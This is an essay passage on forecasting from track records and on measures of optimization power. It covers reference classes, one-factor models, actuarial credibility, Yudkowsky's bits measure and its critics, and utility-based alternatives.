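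Nobody expects blue emeralds, but sensible people would take rival rules about chess seriously. One rule for the player with twenty wins against club players is that she wins nearly all her games. Another is that she beats anyone below master strength and usually loses to anyone above it. The two rules give opposite forecasts for a game against a grandmaster, and more wins against club players wouldn't help to choose between them.

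Goodman argued that preferring the simpler rule doesn't rule out "grue", because simplicity depends on the starting vocabulary. "Grue" looks more complicated than "green" because its definition mentions a date, but someone who grew up with "grue", and with "bleen" for the opposite pattern, would need a date to define "green". Yudkowsky's test by message length also depends on a choice of language, since the number of bits needed to state a hypothesis depends on the code that sender and receiver have agreed on.

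Goodman's solution was to favour words that people have often used to generalize from observed cases to new ones, which he called *entrenched*. This favours "green" over "grue", which has no such history. "Chess rating" is also much more entrenched than "optimization power", which helps Kumar's argument. But common use can also mislead. In the experiments in *What Gives a Diagnostic Label Value?*, both laypeople and mental health professionals rated widely used diagnostic labels as better explanations, even when the explanations were circular.

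### What other people can check

Kumar can accept all this and still reasonably answer that every forecast needs assumptions that go beyond the record, including forecasts from people who talk about optimization. The advantage of a statistical model is that its assumptions are written down, so other people can find the one that failed.

In the Elo system, for example, a player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76. Suppose Anna is rated 200 points above Boris, and Boris 200 points above Clara, but Anna and Clara have never played each other. Anna is then 400 points ahead of Clara, and her expected score is 0.91 per game. This prediction goes beyond the record by assuming that rating leads add up. If Anna then scores only 0.6 per game over fifty games, because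 something in Clara's style troubles her, the difference from 0.91 shows that the assumption failed in this case and by how much. A score of 0.6 could still count as a success for the vaguer prediction that Anna was "a much stronger optimizer".

Roth and Tolbert show how data can settle disagreements between models in general. Suppose two models of the black box have done equally well so far, but for machines of a new kind, one gives a 0.8 chance of a good design and the other gives 0.6. People can treat the machines on which the models disagree as a reference class and collect results from it. The success rate there can't be close to both 0.8 and 0.6, so at least one model must be wrong about that class, and its owner can correct it. If one of the two figures is the true rate, the results from a hundred machines would be closer to the other figure less than 2% of the time.

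A defender of the label can use the same method. Someone who says "by a strong optimizer I mean a box that succeeds at least 80% of the time on machines of kinds it has never made before" has stated a model that can be tested on a hundred new machines. The defender might also say that an Elo rating is already a numerical measure of optimization power at chess. Kumar's objection applies to neither claim, because it concerns the label used without a number, a list of tasks or any condition under which its user would withdraw it. Robin Hanson made a related demand in 2008, when he told Yudkowsky that forecasters should rely on abstractions that people have already tested on many cases.

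All these checks need many cases. Roth and Tolbert accept that their method can't settle the probability of a single event, however carefully someone has stated the model. If there is only one box and it will make only one car, the result can't refute a forecast of 0.6 or one of 0.8. The same is true of a machine that nobody has switched on. Ruth can still write down which earlier machines she has grouped it with, and if that grouping is a mistake, someone who knows the design can tell her why.

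## The label as a summary of how abilities go together

The reader who proposed the black box took a position between Yudkowsky's and Kumar's. In a comment on *Adjectives from the Future*, this reader applied Kumar's complaint to the word "fitness". It doesn't describe any feature of a person, only that he or she can run fast, so saying that a fast runner must be fit seems to add nothing. The reader added that people still find the word useful because running speed, jumping height and the weight someone can lift are strongly correlated. Anyone who predicts Bob's weightlifting from his long jump relies on that correlation, even without mentioning it.

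The reader compared the word "fit" to a compressed message. Suppose someone has every athlete's results in several events, all converted to the same scale, but can send only one number per athlete. The best number is the athlete's mean if the goal is to minimize the receiver's squared errors, and the median if the goal is to minimize the absolute errors. If only one bit can be sent, the reader would use it to report whether the athlete's total is above the median for all athletes, which is roughly what "fit" conveys. The more strongly the events correlate, the less information the message loses.

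On this view, "strong optimizer" is useful to the extent that success at different tasks is correlated. It also matters which results are correlated. The same comment defended the phrase "environmental protection legislation" because politicians who support one such measure are more likely to support others. That correlation helps forecast votes, but not whether an untested law will help the environment, which was Kumar's concern.

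### A model with one common factor

A *one-factor model* makes the idea precise. Each process has a single hidden quantity, its common factor, which accounts for all the correlation between scores on different tasks. Scores on each task are standardized to have mean 0 and variance 1 across the whole class of processes, so a score of 2 is two standard deviations above average. Every pair of tasks has the same correlation, *r*, so a process's score on a task is √*r* times its common factor plus √(1 − *r*) times a part specific to that task.

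Suppose a process has attempted *k* tasks, with a mean score of *m*. Its expected score on a task it hasn't attempted is

*m* · *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

The multiplier comes from ordinary regression. Across the class, the mean of *k* scores has variance (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*, and its covariance with the new score is *r*. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the multiplier.

The table below shows the forecasts for a fifth task when a box has designed four machines with a mean score of 2. The last column assumes that scores follow a bell curve.

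| Correlation *r* | Expected score | Remaining variance | Chance of scoring above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.60 | 78% |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.97 | 35% |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 16% |

Even when *r* is 0.5, the variance falls only from 1 to 0.6, so the forecast of 1.6 has a standard deviation of about 0.77. A longer record would reduce the variance further, but never below 1 − *r*, or 0.5, because part of the result on the new task is specific to that task.

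The multiplier also equals *k*/(*k* + (1 − *r*)/*r*), so a record needs more tasks to reach a given weight when *r* is lower. A weight of 0.8 requires four tasks when *r* is 0.5 and 36 when *r* is 0.1.

In this model a forecaster needs only the number of tasks and the mean score, so "four tasks, mean 2" is as useful as the full list of scores. An adjective alone is much less useful. If "strong" means only that the box is in the top half of its class on four tasks, and *r* is 0.5, a forecaster should expect a score of about 0.5 on a new task, compared with 1.6 if the forecaster knows that the mean is 2. This supports Kumar's preference for ratings over adjectives.

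The same formula applies to a common family of models for success and failure, including the textbook model that Ruth used. That model starts at a probability of 1/2 and has an implicit *r* of 1/3. After two successes the multiplier is 1/2, so the forecast moves halfway from 1/2 to 1, which gives Ruth's 3/4. Although Ruth and Sam agree about what the box has done, her lower figure of 0.6 for the car implies an *r* of about 0.11, and his 0.8 implies about 0.43.

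### Its own record and the records of its class

The box's own record gives *k* and *m*. Estimating *r* requires checking, across many processes in the class, whether those that do well at one task also do well at others. The class also provides the averages and spreads needed to turn raw results into scores. A single record gives some evidence about *r*, since four scores of exactly 2 are about 33 times as probable if *r* is 0.5 as if it is 0.1. But calculating those scores requires knowing how other boxes did.

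In 1918 the actuary Albert Whitney addressed this problem in *The Theory of Experience Rating*, which considered what a machine shop should pay to insure its workers against accidents. If nothing else is known about the shop, it should pay the average rate for machine shops. Otherwise, its rate should be a weighted average of that rate and the one its own accident record suggests. A very large shop's rate can depend almost entirely on its own record, while a small shop should pay close to the average for machine shops, because a few quiet years may be luck. The shop's own record should also get more weight if machine shops really differ in how dangerous they are. Fire insurers did not have to weigh the two, because fires were too rare for one building's record to be worth much. A later actuarial paper, *Experience Rating and Credibility*, found it "most remarkable" that methods meant to rate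 each customer individually make sense only when the insurer also considers the other customers.

Educational testers do the same with pupils. Brennan and Lee (2022), in *Correcting for Bias*, give Truman Kelley's formula, which multiplies a pupil's own score by the test's reliability, multiplies the group's mean by one minus the reliability, and adds the two. If the reliability is 0.8, a pupil who scores 90 in a group that averages 70 gets an estimate of 86.

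Dairy farmers use the one-factor formula with *r* at 0.5. In a worked example on the farming website Engormix, a cow gives 1,000 pounds more milk than her herd mates in one lactation and 600 pounds more in the next. Her average lead is 800 pounds and the multiplier is 2/3, so her expected future lead is about 530 pounds. The value of *r* has to come from records of many animals, because two lactations from one cow can't establish it. *Methods of estimating repeatability and most probable producing ability in beef cattle* (1971), which aimed to forecast a cow's performance from one to three records, first analysed data on 9,515 calves.

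There is good evidence that using other records in this way improves forecasts. *The Future of Indirect Evidence* (Efron, 2010) describes how Carl Morris used the batting averages of 18 baseball players over their first 45 times at bat in the 1970 season to predict their averages for the rest of it. One method used each player's own average. The other moved every average about four-fifths of the way towards the group's average of 0.265. The second method's total squared error was less than a third of the first's.

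The second method wasn't better for everyone. Roberto Clemente was batting 0.400, and it predicted 0.294. He went on to hit 0.346, so the forecast was too low by about as much as his own average was too high. Fans already knew from past experience that Clemente was exceptional, and Efron calls the mistake of relying too much on less talented players to predict such a player's performance the "Clemente problem". The forecasts show that records of a class can improve predictions about its members, but they concern one task repeated many times, so they don't show that success at one task carries over to another.

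In the two-forecaster test, the label "strong optimizer" adds nothing to what Sam knows about the box's own record. It helps him only if it conveys what people have learned from other boxes, or from engineers and companies, about how success at one task correlates with success at another. If Ruth gets those records too, she can estimate *r* herself and Sam loses his advantage. Kumar can therefore say that every forecast rests on track records, as long as he counts the records of other processes. The remaining dispute is whether those processes resemble the new case, which is the reference class problem again.

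Sometimes the resemblance is easy to accept. An expectant mother asked Efron how likely it was that her twin boys were identical. Her doctor had said that a third of all twins are identical, and from this Efron calculated a probability of one half. In his *Rejoinder* (2010), he admits that this takes "a leap of faith" that the doctor's information is relevant and accurate, though an easy one. The resemblance is harder to accept with brain scans. When researchers compared dyslexic and other children at 15,443 points in the brain, a standard test flagged 198 points if they analysed the whole brain together. If they analysed the front and back halves separately, it flagged 281 in the front and none in the back. Efron asks which analysis is correct but doesn't settle the question.

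### Cars, films and laptops

Kumar expected a good car from the black box, but not necessarily a good film or laptop. This implies that *r* is high between success with aeroplanes and success with cars, and lower between success with aeroplanes and success with films.

Suppose scores on different machines correlate at 0.5 with each other, but at only 0.1 with scores on films. If a designer's first four machines have a mean score of 2, the expected score is still 1.6 for a car but only 0.32 for a film. Someone who treats "strong optimizer" as equally informative about every task would predict 1.6 for both. To justify treating machines and films differently, Kumar would need to know about designers who had tried both, just as the commenter needs to know about designers who had tried both aeroplanes and cars.

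People routinely generalize from a single example according to how much they expect a trait to vary within a group. *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) describes an experiment in which participants imagined exploring an island and meeting one member of an unfamiliar tribe, who was brown-skinned and obese. Participants concluded that most of the tribe was brown-skinned, but estimated that a much smaller share was obese. They often explained that members of a tribe have similar skin colour but vary in weight.

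Kemp and colleagues built a statistical model that learns this difference from other tribes. They gave it data on 20 members of each of 20 tribes. Everyone within a tribe had the same skin colour, while obesity rates ranged from 10% to 40%. The model could then infer a new tribe's skin colour almost as well from one member as from 20, but one member was little help in estimating the tribe's obesity rate. A simpler model, with a fixed assumption about how uniform tribes are, learned nothing about the new tribe from the other 20. Ruth's textbook model has the same weakness. After two successes, it would give a 3/4 chance of another whether earlier boxes had each been consistently good or bad, or had all succeeded half the time at random.

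### Where one number is not enough

A single common factor can hide large differences between tasks. In *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, researchers gave three tasks to 38 pied babblers, a kind of wild bird. Scores for learning an association and for learning its reversal correlated at 0.65, but scores for learning an association and for inhibitory control correlated at only 0.14. A bird two standard deviations above average at learning associations should therefore score about 1.3 on reversal and 0.3 on inhibitory control. Yet one summary number accounted for 59.5% of the variation across all three tasks, which might have looked good enough to use for both forecasts. (With only 38 birds, the correlation of 0.14 is very uncertain. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.4.)

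Low correlations are common in this research. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems* cites three animal studies in which 26 of 45 correlations were below 0.25. Imprecise tests may have made some of these correlations too low, a possibility raised in *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities*. If half the variance in each test is noise, two abilities that really correlate at 0.6 will appear to correlate at 0.3.

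The choice of tasks also affects whether a common factor appears. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* reports results for 31 birds on nine tasks. Of the 84 possible sets of six tasks, only 14 produced a significant single factor. Researchers who had used one of those 14 sets might have concluded that the birds had a general ability. Similarly, someone who tests boxes only on machines could find a strong common factor and wrongly extend it to films.

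A pattern found in one population may also be absent in another. Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009), in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, note that human cognitive abilities correlate positively across diverse domains. But *A Modular Mind?* describes research in which one factor was not enough to account for differences among chimpanzees. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* reports a general factor in mice and most of the bird species tested so far, but two factors in song sparrows. Natural selection and AI systems differ from people far more than song sparrows differ from other birds, so a correlation measured in people is weak evidence about either.

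Using a value of *r* from the wrong population can give worse predictions than ignoring the record. Suppose a forecaster has seen four tasks from each process and assumes that *r* is 0.5. If that is correct, the forecaster's average penalty under the logarithmic score is 0.37 bits per new task lower than that of someone who ignores the records and treats every process as average, but if *r* is really 0.1, it is 0.17 bits higher.

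Selection can change the correlation even within one population. Suppose running and lifting ability correlate at 0.5 among people in general, and a club admits only people whose standard scores in the two add up to at least 3, about 4% of the population. Among the members, the correlation is about −0.43, because anyone who got in with a modest lift must be a very fast runner. People mostly use "strong optimizer" for processes that have already stood out, such as world champions, so a correlation measured across ordinary cases may not hold among them.

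## Counting bits: Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power

In 2008 Yudkowsky proposed a numerical measure of the strength of any process with a goal, including natural selection, much as an Elo rating measures strength at chess. Such a measure might answer Kumar's complaint that "powerful optimizer" comes without a figure that anyone could question, if the figure helps with forecasts.

### The calculation

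The measure needs a preference ordering and a baseline distribution. Take the outcome that the process achieved, and add up the baseline probabilities of all outcomes that rank at least as high, including the achieved one. The total is the chance of doing at least as well on the baseline. The optimization power in bits is minus the base-2 logarithm of that chance:

bits = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as the one achieved)

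Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes and a process achieves the second best. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the chance of doing as well at random is 1/4 and the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst would score 0, since every outcome is at least as good as the worst. Each extra bit halves the chance. Twenty bits corresponds to a chance of about one in a million, the figure *Optimization* gives for an optimizer of that power.

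Yudkowsky's simplest version counts possible states and treats them all as equally likely. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) instead uses a default distribution, which represents someone's beliefs about what would happen with no action or with some standard action.

The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable. Yudkowsky points out that someone shuffling the letters of a book would need far more than a trillion tries to get a play as good as Shakespeare's, and a trillion is only 40 bits. A typist who picked characters at random from the alphabet and the space bar would produce even the 18 characters of "to be or not to be" with a probability of only about 2⁻⁸⁶. The line would score a little less than 86 bits, because some other strings of 18 characters are presumably just as good.

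Logarithms also make scores for independent targets additive. A process that hits a one-in-four target (2 bits) and an independent one-in-eight target (3 bits) has hit a joint target of one in 32 (5 bits).

The score counts only effects that matter to the ranking of outcomes. *Measuring Optimization Power* gives the example of a switch that will either save or destroy the world, when nobody knows which way it is set. Forcing it to the safe position counts as one bit of optimization. The laws of thermodynamics require whoever does this to release some disorder elsewhere, perhaps as a little waste heat, but the heat doesn't affect the score because nobody's ranking includes it.

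### Dividing by the resources used

Yudkowsky suggested measuring intelligence by dividing optimization power by the resources used. He had once heard a senior AI researcher suggest rating an AI system by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth, and he thought this treated resources as if they were achievements. He also wanted the measure to reflect breadth across domains, so he defined intelligence in full as "efficient cross-domain optimization".

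A beaver builds dams and a bee builds hives, but neither can do the other's work. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. People can learn to do all three. Natural selection has also produced results, including the beaver and the bee, in many domains, but it needed vast numbers of real trials. Yudkowsky therefore rates it as powerful but, by human standards, extremely stupid.

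Hanson replied that simply dividing by "resources" made little sense, because there are many different kinds of input. As an economist, he would ask how much the output changes when one input changes. Yudkowsky agreed that his division was naive. He imagined one mind that gets 40 bits from a trillion computing steps and another that gets 80 bits from two trillion. Both get the same number of bits per step, but he thought the second mind was probably much better designed.

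Bits are a logarithmic measure, so a process that tries outcomes at random and keeps the best needs about a trillion tries to reach 40 bits, and about a trillion times as many to reach 80. If the number of tries doubles from one trillion to two trillion, a constant ratio of bits to tries would imply 80 bits, but the process will typically reach about 41. The ratio is therefore a poor guide to what a process will do with more resources, which is the forecast it seems best suited to. Yudkowsky accepted that he might have to compare minds only when they had the same resources, which would leave many pairs unranked.

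### Tiny targets that are easy to hit

Shane Legg objected that the size of a target is a bad guide to how hard it is to find. A tiny target in a huge space is easy to reach if a smooth slope leads to it, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to reach if clues to its location are missing or misleading.

A target that scores more bits can be easier to reach. In a space with ten dimensions and 1,024 positions along each, reaching the top of a hill with a single peak scores 100 bits, but a program that always steps uphill will get there in about ten thousand steps at most. Opening a lock with a trillion combinations scores only 40 bits, but takes half a trillion guesses on average if wrong guesses don't reveal how close they are. Phil Goetz, another commenter, noted that the range and number of dimensions of a smooth slope like the hill's can grow without making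 the problem any harder.

One reader suggested converting hard spaces into easy ones before comparing targets. Legg answered that this is always possible, since anyone can list the outcomes from best to worst and pick the first, but that making the list already solves the problem.

A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) compared two tasks. In one, a program gets two numbers and must find what to add to the first to reach the second. In the other, it gets a long logical formula and must find true and false values for the variables that make the formula true. A random guess can have the same chance of success in both, so both answers can earn the same number of bits. But the first task is subtraction, whereas nobody knows a method for the second that is fast on every formula. A program with such a method could solve an enormous range of practical problems.

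A commenter called Toby compared two tasks that each require producing ten million binary digits. In the first, all the digits must be the same. Only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. (Yudkowsky, in his reply, called these "alternating" bits, which would score the same.) In the second, the digits must form an audio file of a pleasant song. Far more strings qualify, so success scores lower, even though writing a song takes much more work than printing ten million zeros with a few lines of code.

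Yudkowsky replied that Toby found the first task easy because he saw the pattern at once. A mind that couldn't see the pattern, but found it easy to sing in audio files, would think the opposite. For someone guessing at random and hearing only "right" or "wrong", the uniform string would be harder. Another reader pointed out that this changes the problem. If the tester reports how close each attempt is, the uniform string is again far easier to find than the song.

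Yudkowsky gave Legg a more general answer. He distinguished between how difficult a problem feels, how much optimization power goes into solving it, and how much intelligence the solver uses. A vastly better programmer might find it trivial to write Deep Blue, but the program would still beat Kasparov just as often. Similarly, people don't find it difficult to keep their hearts beating steadily, although their bodies constantly make adjustments to do so.

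This is a good answer to the charge that the measure rewards trivial programs. The hill-climbing program does reach the peak, however clever or dull a programmer finds the code. But a high score then no longer suggests that the process could do anything else. As Legg replied, Yudkowsky had offered the number as a way "to quantify the power of a mind", and a few lines of code on a cheap computer can earn an enormous score without being a powerful mind in any reasonable sense. A forecaster who knows only that a program scored 100 bits on the hill would be wrong to expect it to score 40 bits on the lock.

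### Exhaustive search, a bank password and a coin

Another reader of *Optimization* pointed out that if time and resources don't count, the best method is usually exhaustive search, which tries every possibility and picks the best. In the 2012 discussion, a defender of the measure replied that it scores the outcome actually achieved. If an AI system will be destroyed in a year unless it produces something, and it spends that year on an exhaustive search that would take a thousand years, it achieves nothing and scores zero. The critic largely conceded the point, but added that the resource limits must be specified, since otherwise ten minutes of exhaustive search would get a different score from ten years of it. The defender replied that this is no problem if the measure is applied to a whole system, including its hardware and power supply, rather than to a method.

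The defence works, but it ties each score to the circumstances in which the system achieved it. If someone gives the same program a faster computer or another year, the old score no longer applies, and the measure provides no way to calculate the new one.

In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, Hanson asked how optimization power differed from wealth, which also lets people achieve unlikely goals. Another commenter imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The idiot can now achieve things that Einstein can't, but nobody would call him more intelligent. Yudkowsky's distinction accounts for this, since he defines power as the ability to shape the world and intelligence as the efficient use of resources. He had already said of a similar case that people who lose their limbs become less powerful but not less intelligent. The source of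 the power still matters a great deal for forecasting, though. If the bank changes the password, the idiot loses his power but Einstein keeps his, and nobody could predict this from their scores alone.

The same commenter imagined an AI system whose only goal is that the next toss of a certain coin doesn't come up heads. The baseline chance of this is at least one half, so the system can score at most one bit. It would get the same score whether it turned the coin over or vaporized it and then built a vast structure around the sun to power endless checks that the coin was gone.

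Yudkowsky's distinction doesn't help here, because he said power meant the ability to shape the world, and the builder has far more of that ability than someone who turns over a coin. The score doesn't reflect this because the goal is so easy to satisfy. Any process has a maximum score, set by the baseline probability of its top-ranked outcome, and processes that reach the maximum all look equally strong. The same problem arose with the chess player who had only beaten club players.

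### From a score to a forecast

A score describes an outcome that has already happened, and anyone who has the track record, the ranking and the baseline can calculate it. That includes Ruth, the forecaster who works without the label, so telling Sam the score gives him no information that she lacks.

It is unclear how to combine several scores into one number for the process. A commenter imagined a machine that solves a puzzle with eight equally likely states and always leaves it in the best one. The machine scores 3 bits per use, so two uses total 6 bits, but it seems odd to say that the machine became stronger because someone used it twice. The commenter proposed using the total to measure the optimization done so far, and the expected score per attempt to measure the machine's power. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* similarly defines the power of an action as its expected score over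 its possible outcomes.

An expected score, however, requires probabilities for future outcomes. Suppose a second machine always leaves the puzzle in one of its two best states, and in three attempts it reaches the second best twice and the best once. Its scores are 2, 2 and 3 bits. The textbook model that Ruth used for the black box then puts the chance of the best state on the next attempt at 2/5. The forecast is a 40% chance of 3 bits and a 60% chance of 2, or 2.4 bits on average. This forecast comes entirely from counting past results and assuming that future attempts will be like them, and the 2/5 can be calculated without measuring anything in bits.

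The average score can't replace those probabilities. One machine might always reach the second-best state and score 2 bits every time. Another might reach the best state half the time and the fourth best the other half, scoring 3 bits or 1. Both average 2 bits, but only the second machine can reach the best state on its next attempt, with probability one half. A low average may also reflect no optimization, since a machine that picks one of the eight states at random averages about 1.1 bits.

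To turn bits into a forecast, a forecaster needs a probability distribution over the process's future scores. The distribution can come from the process's own record, if new attempts resemble old ones, or from the records of similar processes. It can also come from knowing how the process works, for instance that it picks the best of a known number of candidates.

Bits could still be useful as a common scale. An aeroplane's range and a wind turbine's output are measured in different units, but each design can be scored against a baseline of other designs. Those scores could go into the one-factor model, which requires comparable results from different tasks. Estimating the correlation between tasks would still require data on many designers, and percentiles might work just as well as bits, since they contain the same information without the logarithm.

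Even a correct forecast in bits may give little information about how good the result will be. A commenter in the 2012 discussion considered a problem where the best possible solution is worth 1 and half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99. One bit is enough to get 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. The measure uses only the order of outcomes, which is one reason later proposals use utilities.

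One reader in that discussion proposed a test much closer to forecasting, in which several optimizers are put in a room to see whose goal the room satisfies at the end. The reader added that this makes sense only if the ranking is robust, so that an optimizer ranked far above another nearly always wins. Such a ranking would predict new contests, much as Elo ratings do. Scores in bits from separate tasks don't provide a robust ranking, as the hill and the lock show.

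### Evidence that an optimizer is at work

Yudkowsky also argued that highly optimized outcomes are strong evidence for an optimizer, because the more bits an outcome has, the more surprising it would be without one. A commenter objected that this repeats a well-known mistake about *p-values*. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if only chance is at work. Ten bits, for example, corresponds to a p-value of 1/1024. The strength of the evidence depends on a *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the actual result if there is an optimizer, divided by its probability if there isn't.

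The commenter's example was an optimizer known to produce at least 100 bits of optimization whenever it is present. A result of 10 bits is then evidence that the optimizer is absent, even though a random outcome would be at least that good only once in 1,024 tries.

The ratio is easy to calculate if outcomes are finely graded. The probability of scoring between 10 and 11 bits under the baseline is then 1/1024 − 1/2048, or 1/2048. The table compares three assumptions about what an optimizer would do.

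| If an optimizer is present, its score is | Chance of 10 to 11 bits | What such a score indicates |
|---|---|---|
| equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 bits | 1/100 | about 20 to 1 for an optimizer |
| nearly always above 100 bits, but between 10 and 11 once in 100,000 attempts | 1/100,000 | about 49 to 1 against |
| always at least 100 bits | 0 | no optimizer |

The commenter agreed that Yudkowsky's inference works if an optimizer is equally likely to produce any number of bits, as in the first row, but thought he should have stated this assumption. This is again an assumption about the distribution of an optimizer's scores, which a forecaster also needs. People who infer a designer from a car or a watch have a fair idea of what designers produce, but they know much less about what an unfamiliar kind of optimizer would produce.

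### What would have happened otherwise

All of these calculations assume a baseline, but there is often more than one reasonable choice. Yudkowsky's posts mostly use a random selection from the possible outcomes. A summary quoted in *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* (2012) instead uses the probability of reaching the goal if the process weren't present. The two baselines can give very different scores in the airport example. If a driver who turned at random would reach the airport in time once in a thousand trips, the friend scores 10 bits against that baseline. But without the friend's lift, the visitor would probably have taken a taxi and had, say, a 95% chance of arriving in time. Against that baseline, the friend scores 0.07 bits.

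Even a random selection depends on which outcomes count as possible. Suppose a program must print a whole number and prefers small ones, so it prints 0. The same output scores 33 bits if the printer can handle ten digits and 66 bits if it can handle twenty.

The meaning of a forecast in bits also depends on the baseline. Suppose Sam says that the black box will score 20 bits on a car, meaning that only about one baseline design in a million would be as good. If the baseline is random arrangements of atoms, the design would be nothing like a car, because cars are far rarer than one in a million among them. If the baseline is the work of professional engineers, he is predicting a car that only one in a million of their designs could match.

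People tend to use their own abilities as a baseline without noticing. Yudkowsky suggests that human observers give little credit to solutions that seem obvious to them, because they treat those solutions as likely anyway. He thought this was one reason people in 2008 said AI had made no progress. Machines were doing things that random guessing would almost never achieve, but a child could do many of them.

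In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one reader argued that finding the right default distribution is "the entire problem". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the desert taco should score higher. But calculating those scores requires knowing how likely tacos are in each place, which is most of what the measure was supposed to provide. Another reader objected that people who learn how an optimizer works will find its results less surprising, which seems to make it less of an optimizer. A defender replied that the score measures how surprised someone would be if they believed no optimizer was present, which they can ask however much they know. This answers the objection, but the score still depends on what the person believes about a world without the optimizer. People with different beliefs will give the same outcome different scores, so a score is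 of little use to someone who doesn't know the baseline.

Abram Demski, a researcher who works on mathematical theories of agents, pressed this point further in 2023 by asking where the passenger in the airport example would get a baseline. The passenger expects to arrive whichever way the friend turns, so his real beliefs won't do. If he gives arrival a 99% chance, it scores only 0.014 bits. To get a high score, he must imagine the same car and the same streets with a driver who turns at random. That means forgetting the friend's skill while keeping the rest of his beliefs, which he can only do if he already knows which part of the world is the agent. Demski concluded that the measure can only check an existing judgement that something is an agent. His alternative needs no imagined baseline. Roughly, Alice regards Bob as an agent pursuing a goal if, on learning what Bob chose, she would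 make the same choice herself to pursue that goal.

A reader replied that people have little trouble with this kind of forgetting. To judge a friend's competence, the reader imagines what a typical person would do in the friend's place and compares that with what the friend does. Demski agreed that people can often do this, but doubted that anyone could formalize it satisfactorily without first having a way to detect agents.

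The reader also described a case in which nobody has to forget anything. Someone climbs a hill expecting to see a natural forest on the other side, and instead sees a grid of suburban houses. The climber's baseline is what they actually believed a moment earlier, and the houses are so improbable on that baseline that the climber immediately infers that people have been building there. The airport passenger, by contrast, was confident of arriving before he got into the car, because of what he knew about his friend, and would have been just as confident without calculating a score.

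## Measures that use utilities, and a proof of what they cannot do

Yudkowsky's measure in bits depends only on the order of the outcomes, not on how far apart they are, which is a problem when a process produces gambles instead of certain results. Several writers have tried to replace the ranking with a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number for how much it is worth. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the relative sizes of the gaps between the numbers are not. An action's *expected utility* is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

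Utilities can be derived from choices between gambles, as John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s. Suppose someone is indifferent between a middling outcome for certain and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of the best outcome and a 1/4 chance of the worst. The middling outcome's utility is then three quarters of the way from the worst to the best. If the worst has utility 0 and the best has 4, the middling one has 3.

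### What ranks leave out

*Optimisation Measures* (Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) uses those three utilities to show how bits can mislead. The three outcomes are equally likely on the baseline, so the worst scores 0 bits, the middle one 0.58 and the best 1.58. A gamble's score is the average of the scores of its possible outcomes.

| What happens | Expected utility | Average bits |
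|---|---|---|
| The middle outcome for certain | 3 | 0.58 |
| The baseline, left alone | 2.33 | 0.72 |
| An even gamble between worst and best | 2 | 0.79 |

Ranking the three rows by bits reverses their correct order. The gamble has the highest score, even though it is worse than leaving the baseline alone.

Stuart Armstrong had raised a related worry in 2012, when he opened the discussion in *How to measure optimisation power*. He wrote that bits measure how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. He saw no reason to fear an AI system whose solution was ten thousand bits harder to find than a human's but only slightly better. He had no formula, but he suggested reversing some measures he had devised for keeping a system's impact small, so that they would detect large departures from the status quo. A large fire is also a large departure from the status quo, so this approach alone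 wouldn't distinguish it from a good design.

One exchange in that discussion was about two investors, one maximizing dollars and the other the logarithm of dollars. They rank all final sums identically but rank gambles differently. Offered either $400,000 for certain or a gamble with equal chances of paying $1,000,000 or $100,000, the first investor takes the gamble, which averages $550,000. The second takes the certain sum, because on a logarithmic scale the gamble is worth only about as much as a certain $316,000.

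About two weeks later, Armstrong looked at a pair like the two puzzle machines described earlier, where one always reaches the second-best of eight states and the other has an even chance of reaching the best or the fourth best. If the best state's utility rises to ten trillion while the others stay between 0 and 6, the gamble is far better. If the second-best state's utility then rises to ten trillion minus one, the certain result is nearly twice as good as the gamble. Both machines average 2 bits throughout. Armstrong also tried counting every gamble as an outcome, with outcomes spread evenly over a continuous space. But getting the best state for certain is then a single point with baseline probability zero, so its score is infinite.

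States that are only ranked can't be averaged. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) compares a process that has an even chance of reaching the best or third-best state with one that reaches the second best 99% of the time and the fourth best otherwise. The ranking alone doesn't determine which process does better. The same problem arises without chance when a process passes through many states over time, because a ranking identifies the worst, median or best state along the way but not their average. Scoring each state in bits gives numbers that can be added, but the best process is then the one with the highest expected total, so the task is again to maximize an expected value.

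### Putting utilities into the formula

Yudkowsky had sketched a version with utilities himself in *Measuring Optimization Power*, based on how improbably high a plan's expected utility is among all possible plans. If only one plan in a thousand does as well, the plan scores about 10 bits. This handles gambles correctly, since it ranks plans by expected utility, but it requires a list of plans, and merging several near-identical plans into one changes the score. Alex Mennen made this objection to a similar score that levin (2018) proposed in *A universal score for optimizers*. An agent that picks the best of ten plans scores 3.3 bits, but only 2.3 if six of the poor plans are trivial variants that count as one. Mennen added that the score ignores how much better one option is than another. An agent that takes an option worth 0.9 when the others are worth 0 and 1 scores the same as one that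 takes an option worth 0.1 when the others are worth 0 and 1.

Alex Altair took a different approach in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012). He wanted the score to be positive when expected utility is rising and negative when it is falling. He also wanted constant positive power to mean exponential growth, because he thought it natural for optimization processes to improve themselves and get better and better returns. The plain rate of change fails the second test, since a constant rate gives growth in a straight line. Dividing the rate by expected utility fixes that, but then a process whose expected utility is negative and falling gets a positive score. So Altair divided by the absolute value:

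power = (rate of change of expected utility) / |expected utility|

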